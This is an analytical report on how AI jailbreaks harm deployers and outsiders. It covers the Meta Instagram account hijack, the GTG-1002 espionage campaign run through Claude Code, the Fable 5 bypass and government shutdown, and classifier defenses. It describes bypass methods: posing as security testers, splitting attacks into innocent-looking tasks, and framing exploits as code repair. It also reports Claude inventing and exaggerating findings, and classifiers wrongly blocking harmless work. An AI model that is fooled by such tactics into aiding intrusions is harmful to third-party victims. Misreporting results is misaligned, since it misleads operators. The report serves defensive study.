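The best-documented harm to a deployer's customers happened at Meta, where hackers used an AI support assistant to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts. Meta had introduced the assistant in March 2026 to handle account problems from start to finish, including password resets. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that it was meant to replace human agents for routine cases. Recovering a locked account had often taken weeks. At the launch, Meta said it was "rigorously testing" its AI systems, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta's AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026).

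Attackers found that they could claim somebody else's account and have the assistant send the recovery message to their own email address. They disguised their location to appear near the account's owner. They could then use the message to set a new password and log in. The method required no malware or stolen password, and a video showing it circulated on the messaging service Telegram.

Many of the targets were short usernames that collectors pay for. The attackers boasted that their haul was worth more than half a million dollars, according to Krebs on Security (2026). Other targets were prominent accounts, including those of the Obama White House and the US Space Force's most senior enlisted member, where pro-Iranian images appeared. Computing's *Meta AI flaw allowed hackers to seize Instagram accounts, company confirms* also lists the beauty retailer Sephora as an apparent victim. Meta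 confirmed the hack of the Obama White House account but disputed that it involved this method.

The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the start of the breach to 17 April 2026 and Meta's discovery of it to 31 May, so attackers could exploit the weakness for about six weeks. Meta wrote that it disabled the tool that day and cancelled the password links the attackers had obtained. On 1 June a spokesman said the problem was fixed. More users reported on 2 June that they had lost their accounts, and people in the Telegram channels insisted that the method still worked. Those users may have lost their accounts earlier and only just noticed, or the first repair may have been incomplete.

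The Maine notice lists 20,225 people affected, 30 of them in Maine. That total is closer to a maximum, although *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from the newsletter this week in security, describes it as "at least" 20,225. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains how the company counted the 37 people affected there. It included users whose password somebody had reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication, and whose account an outsider had probably entered. Some of the resets may have been requested by the accounts' owners, so Meta calls the Nebraska figure an upper bound. SecurityWeek applies the same caution to the national total.

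Reports conflict about whether two-factor authentication stopped the attack. This protection requires users to log in with something in addition to their password, such as a code sent to their phone. Meta's letter states that the attackers could log in only if the account owner had not turned it on. Krebs on Security reports that the attackers said their method failed against accounts that had it. But according to LatestLY's *Meta Security Breach*, a news article written with the help of AI tools, some users with two-factor authentication also reported losing control of their accounts.

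The first version is much better supported, because Meta and the attackers agreed on it despite having opposite interests. Meta's total cannot confirm it, since Meta excluded protected accounts from the count. The contrary reports may have arisen because an attacker could still change the password on a protected account. The owner would have received alarming messages and might have been unable to log in with the old password, even though the attacker never got in. Some people may also have been victims of a different attack.

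Meta says it does not know what information, if any, the attackers read. They could have accessed private messages, photographs, dates of birth, phone numbers and linked services. The same simple method worked on any account without two-factor authentication, so each additional victim took almost no extra effort.

### A jailbreak or a missing identity check?

News reports generally wrote that the attackers had "tricked" the assistant, but Meta's lawyer wrote that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and that, because of a bug, a separate part of the code failed to compare the new email address with the one on file. The system should have rejected the request, but it sent the link.

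The available evidence favours this explanation, although Meta has a reason to prefer it, because it was promoting the assistant as a product and a software bug sounds easier to fix than an AI that is easily fooled. The attackers' videos show plain requests, without the elaborate persuasion that normally gets a model past a refusal. Meta also promised to repair the email check before restoring the tool, which would do little good if the problem were how easily the assistant is fooled.

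The incident was probably not a jailbreak by the definition used here, because the software lacked the safeguard that should have prevented the reset. It was not prompt injection in any useful sense either, since the assistant's job was to act on what users typed. It would have been a jailbreak if Meta had instructed the assistant to demand proof of ownership and the attackers had persuaded it to skip that step. A published conversation in which the assistant first refused the reset and then carried it out would settle the question.

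The answer affects which safeguard should have prevented the harm. A model with a perfect score on every jailbreak test in the previous sections could have sent the same links, because it had no reason to refuse. A check in ordinary code, like the furniture shop's refund limit, would have prevented it by comparing the two email addresses. No one would have called the same bug in a website form an AI incident, but it would have been just as dangerous.

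The case therefore supports the other part of the argument, that harm grows when firms give models more authority. It does not show that models are easy to jailbreak, and its 20,225 accounts do not belong in a tally of jailbreak victims. Before March, a stranger who wanted somebody's account might have had to deceive a support worker, steal the owner's password or bribe a phone company employee. The assistant gave every stranger a quick route to the reset function at any hour.

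Human support staff can be tricked too. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the telecoms company Lumen, told Krebs on Security that AI bots are just as eager to help and just as easy to trick. But Meta's assistant handled every request the same way, whereas an attacker who fools one employee has to start again with the next, and a suspicious employee may warn the others.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

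A clearer case of a jailbreak came to light in November 2025. In Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company described an operation that it had detected in mid-September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack about 30 organisations in several countries. They included large technology companies, banks and other financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins. (Some news coverage turned the 30 targets into 30 breaches.)

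These organisations were outsiders, and whether they used AI themselves made no difference to their risk.

The attackers got past Claude's safety training by claiming to work for legitimate security firms that were testing their clients' defences, a lawful job that involves many of the same steps as a real attack. Their software also split the operation into small technical tasks that each looked acceptable and did not reveal the overall purpose. Anthropic's safeguards around the model eventually caught the operation because it went on for so long, but only after the attackers had stolen data. Anthropic then spent ten days investigating, banning accounts and warning victims.

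A human operator chose each target. Claude then mapped the target's network, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen information by its value to an intelligence service. People approved the move from scouting to attacking, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of which data to take. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. At its busiest, the system made several requests per second, far more than people could have typed.

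Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. These weaknesses are those of a 2025 model and are a poor guide to how a current model would perform.

### What outside experts doubted

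The 80% to 90% figure attracted the most criticism. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of St. Gallen, found it hard to believe, according to Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*. She saw the attack as a "hybrid model" in which people directed an advanced form of automation, and thought existing software could be similarly efficient. Seun Ajao, a data scientist at Manchester Metropolitan University, found much of the account plausible but probably overstated.

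Part of the disagreement is about what counts as work. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes. Those times don't include building the software that divided up the tasks, connected Claude to hacking tools and kept track of the results, which the attackers had to do first. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that building it was the hardest part and took a great deal of human effort (*China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*). The percentage leaves that effort out because it covers only who carried out the steps of the attack.

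Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that let other organisations check whether the same group has attacked them. He also pointed out that the techniques were standard and existing defences could detect them. Klein answered that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with organisations that had agreements with it. That may have helped those organisations, but the public still could not check the story. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted to know which tasks AI had really speeded up and how often people had to step in.

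Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, questioned why a Chinese state group would use Claude Code. She told CyberScoop that the group could have used a private model and must have expected an American company with a large security team to notice. She suggested that the attackers wanted publicity, perhaps to send Washington a message. This is speculation, and Claude Code may simply have been the best tool they could get.

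These critics questioned how much harm the jailbreak added, but none showed that the break-ins had not happened. The group relied mostly on free tools that professional testers use, and a state-backed team could probably have attacked the same organisations without Claude. Klein estimates that the work would otherwise have needed about ten people. If he is right, the model mainly let a few operators do the work of a larger team, which matters most for attackers who could never have hired one. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and NYU, similarly told Live Science that the attacks themselves were trivial but the self-driven coordination was frightening.

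### Outsiders harmed since then

Before GTG-1002, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) had described a large extortion operation that used Claude Code, with people giving most of the directions. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that every type of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals, had adopted the more automated approach of GTG-1002. Coordination, which Klein called the hardest part, has become easier because anyone can now download software that provides much of it.

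The victims in the newer cases include many people who have never dealt with the attackers' direct targets. A group with links to Russian intelligence used Claude in operations that took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. A lone French-speaking activist copied about 140,000 records from a platform for managing political campaigns, including information about people's political opinions. ShinyHunters affiliates stole over a terabyte of data from one technology company, including millions of payment card records. After breaking into a company that supplied software to other businesses, they extracted the data of about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

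It is less certain than in the 2025 campaign how much of this required a jailbreak. Anthropic mainly describes what the attackers did with Claude. Some steps, such as writing a script to export a database, are ordinary programming unless the database belongs to someone else. Anthropic selected these cases as the most notable it had found, and it emphasises that they are not typical misuse.

Almost all the cases involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its more powerful Fable and Mythos models, which have additional safeguards against hacking. That fits evidence that strong defences deter or stop many attackers. But Anthropic can only report the activity it detects, and it cannot see what the same people do with other companies' models or with open-weight models on their own computers.

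## How can one jailbreak cut off every customer of a model?

A jailbreak can harm a model's customers even if no criminal uses it, because a provider or a government may withdraw the whole model in response. Customers of Claude Fable 5 lost access this way in June 2026, three days after the model's release.

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. The company says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Safeguards were therefore the main difference between the model anyone could buy and the one Anthropic reserved for a few organisations.

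Researchers at Amazon got past those safeguards by disguising a security exercise as a request to repair code, according to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*. Fable 5 then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Amazon had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. It had invested $13 billion in Anthropic and could add another $20 billion, as Jacobs reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval*. It also resells Claude models through its cloud service, AWS, so its own customers were among those who lost access to Fable 5.

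On 12 June, after learning of Amazon's report, the US government applied export controls to both models. Under American export law, letting a foreigner use controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States, and this order barred foreign nationals from using the models wherever they were. It also covered Anthropic's own non-citizen staff, according to Tom's Hardware. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

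The shutdown was so broad partly because the order applied to whole models rather than to the technique Amazon had reported. The order also divided users by nationality, which Anthropic could not check. If the company had already known every user's nationality, its American customers could have kept working. A provider can repair a hosted model for every customer at once because it controls the model centrally. The same control lets the provider, or a government with power over the provider, switch the model off for all of them.

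### What customers lost and kept

Fable 5 became unavailable on Anthropic's chat service, coding agent and API, and on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The order did not cover Anthropic's older models, so firms could go back to Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic later chose as Fable 5's fallback. The financial losses are hard to estimate because news coverage lists the affected services but not the firms.

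Customers' losses were probably small, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and a careful firm tests a new model for longer than that before putting it into production. Most customers' working software still ran on an older model. The same order against a model that thousands of firms had used for a year would have stopped live services and regular work. The Fable 5 case shows that a government can cut off every customer overnight, but it is a poor guide to how much that would cost with a widely used model.

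Access came back in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services the next day, 19 days after the suspension, though many headlines said two weeks. Customers of the three cloud companies had to wait longer and were promised access "as quickly as possible". Glasswing partners outside the first American group were also still waiting for Mythos 5, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* said it was unclear whether the EU would get access.

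### The terms of the return

The model came back stricter, with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, according to the company, the model may give some information but not enough detail to help an attacker. The figure covers only that technique, and Anthropic does not explain what it counted as a case. The subheading of Jacobs's article makes the much larger claim that the new safeguards block nearly all known exploits.

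Anthropic concedes that the classifier behind this protection flags customers' harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to block more harmless requests than those of any earlier Claude model, and users had complained about it at the first release, according to The Decoder. The problem is greatest in the kind of work that the bypass imitated, because a programmer who wants to repair a flaw and an attacker who wants to exploit it both need to find it first.

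When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. This is gentler than a refusal, but a deployer can no longer be sure which model will answer. Suppose, for illustration, that the classifier wrongly flags 2% of an agent's requests, each independently of the others. An agent that makes 50 requests to finish a job would then have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer from Opus 4.8. A firm that tested its agent only on Fable 5 would not have tested it on a mix of the two models.

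Anthropic also committed to giving the government earlier access to models that advance national-security capabilities, and to their safeguards. It will notify officials of significant jailbreaks, share the resulting fixes for independent testing, and set aside computing power for government research. These commitments may make another sudden order less likely, since officials would hear about a jailbreak from Anthropic along with a proposed fix. Outside researchers can now submit suspected cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws.

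### Was the bypass serious?

Anthropic mainly argues that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had identified in Amazon's report. All eight models it tried, including the small and inexpensive Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. Because Kimi K2.7 is an open-weight model, an export order on Fable 5 could not have kept that ability from anyone. Anthropic calls the bypass a borderline case that involved only routine defensive work.

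Techzine agrees that the jailbreak was "minor" at most, but admits that it knew very little about the specifics. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, provide some indirect support. They examined the safeguards from before and after the fix and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". However, this is Anthropic's account of their verdict, and safeguards that are generally strong can still have one serious flaw. FAR.AI's finding of no universal jailbreak in Fable 5 has the same limit, and it came a month after the fix.

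The administration acted as though the bypass were serious, but its public remarks at the end of the dispute were about the settlement. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick, who wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". No American law had required earlier models to be approved. President Trump said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had "responded very responsibly".

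There is a reasonable case for the order, whether or not officials had it in mind. Amazon's report contained a sample of what the technique could produce. Even if weaker models can reproduce that sample, the technique might have produced something more dangerous, especially from a model with the same foundations as Mythos 5. On 12 June, nobody outside Amazon and Anthropic had had much time to find out. An official who expected Mythos-level hacking to become available to everyone could sensibly prefer to stop access first and investigate afterwards.

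Anthropic replies that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos. If that is right, the argument fails, but the company was judging its own product and does not describe the tests behind its conclusion. It also does not say how many attempts the weaker models needed to match Fable 5, or whether its testers pointed them to the right part of the code, which would make a flaw much easier to find.

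Anthropic's rules also make the bypass look slightly worse than its summary suggests. In July Anthropic published a list of the cyber activities that Fable 5's classifiers should stop. The classifiers only partly block low-risk activities, such as finding flaws that other models can already find. For now, they should block high-risk activities, such as developing exploits, and the company says separately that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. The one demonstration in Amazon's report therefore seems to be something the safeguards were meant to prevent, even though any of the eight models could write it. But security staff often need such a demonstration to prove that a flaw is real, so "routine defensive work" may still be a fair description.

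The published evidence better supports Anthropic's account of what the bypass produced. The government's position is easier to defend as a precaution taken under uncertainty than as a judgement of severity. Even as a precaution, the cutoff was drastic, because officials finally accepted a classifier aimed mainly at one technique, which they could have demanded without cutting off anyone except the users whose requests it blocked. But the classifier took time to train, and a government that feared the worst might not have been willing to wait.

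### A common scale for severity

After the episode, Anthropic complained that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, whose founding members are Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It resembles CVSS, which security staff use to rate ordinary software flaws. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the ratings before then, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

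The framework scores a jailbreak from 0 to 3 on each of four components. The first two measure severity and the other two measure likelihood.

| Component | A score of 0 means | A score of 3 means |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | no improvement on existing tools and models | attacks about as capable as the model could manage without safeguards |
| Capability scope | one specific action or target | at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack, with no redesign |
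| Ease of deployment | a highly skilled person has to steer it | a novice can automate an attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | finding it takes heavy spending, special access or special equipment | anyone can look it up |

The scores combine into a final rating from low to critical, but capability gain counts for more than the rest because it limits how low or high the rating can go. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbroken model that helps flood a website with traffic to knock it offline. Criminals already sell that service, so the jailbreak gains an attacker nothing and its rating stays at the bottom, however easy it is to use. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak that scores zero can still be harmful, and that a provider should handle it through its normal policies and ordinary security ratings.

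Anthropic had published an earlier draft of such a scale in July, with five levels from CJS-0 ("Informational") to CJS-4 ("Critical"), each meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Its four axes are nearly the same as the Forum's. If the score for capability gain is zero, scoring stops. Otherwise the sum of the four scores determines a provisional level, which reviewers may raise but never lower, for example when the provider has no quick fix or when a narrow technique has uncovered a critical flaw in very widely used software. The capability-gain score is lower if the model produces many wrong answers and only an expert could pick out the useful ones.

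Tom's Hardware calls the two documents strikingly similar but has no confirmation that Anthropic helped write the second. The overlap deserves some attention because Anthropic had defended Fable 5 by arguing that the bypass offered no capability gain, and capability gain is decisive on both scales. When Anthropic first listed the four criteria on 30 June, it did not say that a zero on one of them would settle the result. Still, making capability gain decisive is sound, because a jailbreak that offers none adds little to the total harm.

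### The Fable 5 bypass on the Forum's scale

The scores below are illustrative. Neither Anthropic nor the government has published a rating of the bypass on this scale. The right-hand column is a reconstruction of what someone would have to believe to justify the order.

| Component | Anthropic's account | An account that would justify the order |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 3 |
| Capability scope | 1 | 1 |
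| Ease of deployment | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of discovery | 2 | 2 |
| Simple sum | 4 | 7 |

Three of the scores can be the same on both accounts. The technique found several vulnerabilities and was not limited to a single target, but finding a flaw and demonstrating it are closely related tasks, which suggests a 1 for scope. Anyone could type the request, but someone would still have had to turn the results into a working attack, which suggests a 1 for deployment. Discovery gets a 2 because the method was a simple change of wording, although it was not yet public on 12 June. Someone else might choose slightly different scores without changing the comparison.

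The two accounts then differ only on capability gain. Simple sums would put the ratings at 4 and 7 out of 12, a moderate gap. The floor and ceiling make the gap much wider, because Anthropic's zero for capability gain keeps its rating at the bottom despite the other 4 points, while the other account's 3 keeps its rating high despite the narrow scope.

An experiment could show which score is right. Testers would choose hacking tasks that Mythos 5 can do and weaker models cannot, then use the same technique to attempt them on Fable 5 as it was before the fix. The gain was real if Fable 5 completed the tasks, but Anthropic was right if it did only what Haiku 4.5 can do. CAISI has had access to the old safeguards and could publish such a result.

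Nobody could have given a rating this firm on 12 June, because the review of Amazon's report took about two weeks and the order took effect on the day the government issued it. The scale depends on comparisons with other models, which take time, so in an emergency officials would have to act on a provisional score, and a cautious official would probably pick a high one. Both sides can use the framework to describe their disagreement in the same terms and to identify which fact to check first, but it does not oblige a government to wait for the answer.

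The Forum's scale has a moving baseline, as does Anthropic's draft, in which a jailbreak that finds Log4Shell would rate zero today. If a company releases a capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of everybody else's models get lower severity ratings. That makes sense as a measure of additional harm, but providers could cite low ratings while attackers' abilities grew.

A low rating would not reassure most deployers either. The framework covers cyberattacks, and a customer who talks the furniture shop's assistant into an undeserved refund gains no hacking ability. Anthropic's cyber classifiers also exclude fraud and scams that don't involve malicious software, though other classifiers handle some of these.

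### Depending on one provider

Most of the harm that jailbreaks do to a deployer depends at least partly on the deployer's own choices, such as how much its assistant may refund, but the harm from a withdrawal like that of Fable 5 does not. Even with perfect filters and no hostile customers, the shop would have lost the model because of what somebody else had shown the model could do.

Suppose the shop loses $500 a day while its assistant is down. A 19-day suspension costs $9,500. With a second model ready to take over within a day, the cost is $500, so the backup saves $9,000 each time. If testing and maintaining it costs $1,800 a year, it is worth having only if the yearly chance of such a suspension is above 20%. A shop that puts the chance at 5% will reasonably go without, unless the backup also pays for itself during ordinary outages. But if 10,000 similar shops reach the same conclusion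 about the same model, one order costs them $95 million together, and all of them go looking for a replacement in the same week. (All these figures are invented.)

Trout and colleagues found that most developers of AI applications keep a backup from another provider, but its value depends on what causes the shutdown. An older model from the same provider is the easiest replacement because the software around it barely has to change. That was enough in June, but it would have been useless if the order had covered the whole company. A rival's model protects against a company-wide order if the firm has tested its instructions and tools on that model. It protects less well against a government that treats all leading models alike. After the Fable 5 order, OpenAI held back a general release of its GPT-5.6 models and introduced them in stages. Techzine thinks the order had frightened OpenAI. If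 so, the bypass at Anthropic also delayed access for OpenAI's customers.

An open-weight model on the firm's own server is the hardest to withdraw, since nobody can switch off a copy remotely. But such models are generally easier to jailbreak, so a firm that chooses one to avoid a sudden shutdown may see more attacks succeed.

Customers outside the United States are more exposed to a cutoff than American ones. The order was aimed at foreign nationals, and Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell the two groups apart. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls based on users' nationality. Such controls would have let American firms keep access in June. They would also make a future order easier to issue, because the government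 could cut off foreigners without disrupting its own economy. Nationality checks would be awkward at best for a company with a public chat window, such as a furniture shop that answers questions about its sofas.

Politics partly determines how likely another suspension is. Jacobs recounts that Anthropic and the administration had already quarrelled over military uses of AI and exports of advanced chips, and that Trump had called Anthropic a "radical-left, woke company". Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the outcome as a fragile truce. A firm choosing a model can compare prices and test scores, but it has no good way to judge how long a provider will stay on good terms with its government.

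A predictable procedure would reduce that uncertainty. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* considers the lack of one the main lesson of the episode. An executive order of 2 June had asked companies to give the government access to new models 30 days before release, but Anthropic released Fable 5 a week after the order. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models. Early tests could catch some bypasses before customers depend on a model, but people could still discover others later.

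The episode may also discourage people from reporting jailbreaks. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell them. Amazon was an investor in Anthropic, and its researchers' report still led to a worldwide shutdown. A deployer that finds a similar jailbreak in the model behind its product now has to consider that reporting it might take the product offline, while keeping quiet leaves every other customer exposed.

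## What can providers and deployers do, and what does it cost?

A deployer that finds a jailbreak in the hosted model behind its product cannot fix it, because only the provider can retrain the model or change the classifiers around it. But the deployer decides what a jailbroken model can do in its product, and the provider has little control over that.

### Two sets of tools

Scale AI lists a provider's safeguards as refusal training, filters and account monitoring. A provider can also patch a jailbreak once it knows of one. A deployer gets all of this without any work, but usually cannot inspect or adjust it. Account monitoring also works less well for a deployer's traffic than for a chat service's, because thousands of the furniture shop's customers reach the model through the shop's single account. If the provider closes that account over one abusive customer, it shuts out all the others.

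The shop's own measures apply to everything around the model. It can limit the assistant's permissions, for instance so that the assistant cannot change a delivery address. It can also check identity and authority in ordinary code. When the assistant requests a refund, the shop's software takes the customer's identity from the login rather than from the conversation, confirms that the order belongs to that customer, and sends the money only to the card that paid. Meta's software lacked a check of this kind when attackers took over Instagram accounts. The shop can require an employee's approval for costly actions, and it can log every tool request and the text that led to it so that staff can find and reverse mistakes. No provider can do this work for the shop, because it doesn't know what each customer bought.

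The shop also has to test the finished product, with the tools and outside documents connected and in the languages its customers use. The effect of language is hard to predict. Several earlier studies found that translating a request into a less common language weakened refusals, but *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) tested models with the same harmful requests in English and Korean and found that they generally gave less harmful content in Korean. A Korean shop therefore cannot tell from an English test whether its assistant will be too lax or too strict.

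### How a classifier works

Classifiers have the most detailed published tests of all these measures. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built its first classifiers. The developers write a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about which subjects are permitted and which are forbidden. The rules might forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals but allow an explanation of household chemicals. A model without safety training then writes many examples of permitted and forbidden requests and answers. Software makes variants of these examples by translating them, rephrasing them and adding known styles of jailbreak. The developers use the examples, along with ordinary harmless conversations, to train the classifier, a model that scores how harmful a text is likely to be. They then choose a threshold score above which the system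 blocks the text.

One classifier scores the customer's message before the model answers. Another scores the answer after each new token and cuts it off as soon as the score passes the threshold. Customers don't have to wait for the system to check a whole answer, though a few will see a reply stop partway. To cover a new danger, the provider edits the rules, generates new examples and retrains the classifiers.

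Sharma and colleagues tested two systems, and the good results for one can't be combined with those for the other. To test one of them, a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people, of whom about 183 took an active part, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that could get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After more than 3,000 hours of attempts, no single report had obtained all ten answers with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's chat service, which was too much for any company to sell it.

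The second system was usable. It covered only chemical weapons, and the researchers tested it with a fixed set of automated attacks instead of human attackers. The classifiers cut the attacks' success rate from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*. They refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations, or about 19 in a sample of 5,000, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

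One report in the human test looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers traced it to a mistake in how they had connected the classifier to the rest of the system. A deployer can make a similar mistake with its own filters, which is another reason to test the whole product.

### The 2026 version

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) made three changes to the design. They replaced the separate checks with an "exchange" classifier that reads the answer together with the request, because some answers look harmless without the request. To save money, they added a small language model that screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to the exchange classifier. They then replaced the small model with a linear probe, a simple formula that turns numbers the protected model has already computed into a harmfulness score. On one medium-sized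 open-weight model, a probe would need about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with eight billion for a small separate model.

When the probe's score is high enough, the classifier scores the exchange as well, and the system combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Paid testers attacked each design, trying to get detailed answers to eight dangerous questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

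| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Live traffic refused | Computing cost (older design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate checks | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The fall in cost is the clearest result. Anthropic estimates that the final design adds about 1% to the cost of running one of its models. If a provider passed on the whole cost, a firm spending $10,000 a month on a model would pay about $100 more, compared with $2,370 more under the 2025 system.

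Anthropic also advertises an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from the 2025 study. In the 2026 tests, the final design refused only about a third less often than the older design, and slightly more often than the two intermediate designs.

The improvement in robustness is less certain, because it depends on a single vulnerability. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and testers would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The questions and payments also changed between rounds. Still, nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final design in about 1,700 hours, which is encouraging. Paid testers had not found one for the two-stage design without the probe either, but experts outside the programme later did, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

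### Layers that fail together

Providers and deployers often defend imperfect safeguards by pointing out that they use several. Suppose an attack has to get past three layers, each of which misses 10% of attacks. If the misses are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of attacks, or 1 in 1,000, get through all three. If all three layers miss the same attacks, 100 in 1,000 get through, and the second and third layers add no protection.

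In most real systems, the layers probably share some weaknesses but not all. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks on their own, and half of the attacks that beat one layer also beat the next, 2.5% get through all three. That compares with 10% for a single layer and 0.1% for three layers that fail independently.

Sharma and colleagues measured how much each layer added on a sample of the human testers' prompts. With safety training alone, about 14% of attempts succeeded. An input classifier reduced that to 2%, and an output classifier to 0.5%. The output classifier therefore stopped about three-quarters of what the input classifier had missed, so the two did not fail on all the same attacks. (The sample came from testers who were attacking similar classifiers, and 84% of their prompts failed even on a model with no safety training at all.)

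The probe is useful for the same reason. Cunningham and colleagues compared scores on about 7,000 exchanges from human testers. The probe's scores agreed less with the small classifier's than two classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, even though the probe costs almost nothing to run. A deployer can apply this by buying a filter that runs on a different model from its assistant.

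### Fifty wrongful blocks for each correct one

Classifiers also wrongly block some harmless requests, which far outnumber hostile ones. Suppose one request in 10,000 is hostile, and a filter catches 99% of hostile requests but wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, 100 are hostile, and the filter catches 99 of them. It also blocks about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless requests, or about 50 for every hostile request it catches.

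Catching the last 1% of attacks would barely change the ratio of wrongful blocks to caught attacks. Reducing wrongful blocks to 0.05% of harmless requests would bring it down to about five to one. Filtering only traffic where attacks are more common, as the two-stage design does, would also lower it. Anthropic's probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage. If those included every hostile request in the example, the same filter would wrongly block about 275 harmless requests instead of 5,000, or about three for each attack it caught. The true number would be higher, because the harmless requests that reach the second stage are those that look suspicious.

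A deployer that installs its own filter may wrongly block far more prompts for each attack it stops. Onitiju and Vakilinia built a filter that screens prompts in four steps, from a search for known attack phrases to a layer that keeps learning from new attacks. It detected 83% of attacks on average and raised a false alarm on 5% of harmless prompts. If one request in 10,000 is hostile, that is about 600 wrongful blocks for each correct one. A furniture shop that receives 1,000 messages a day would block about 50 harmless messages daily and stop an attack about once every 12 days. The filter would be more useful if a warning only switched off the assistant's ability to issue refunds for the rest of the conversation, because customers asking about other things, such as a delivery date, would not be affected.

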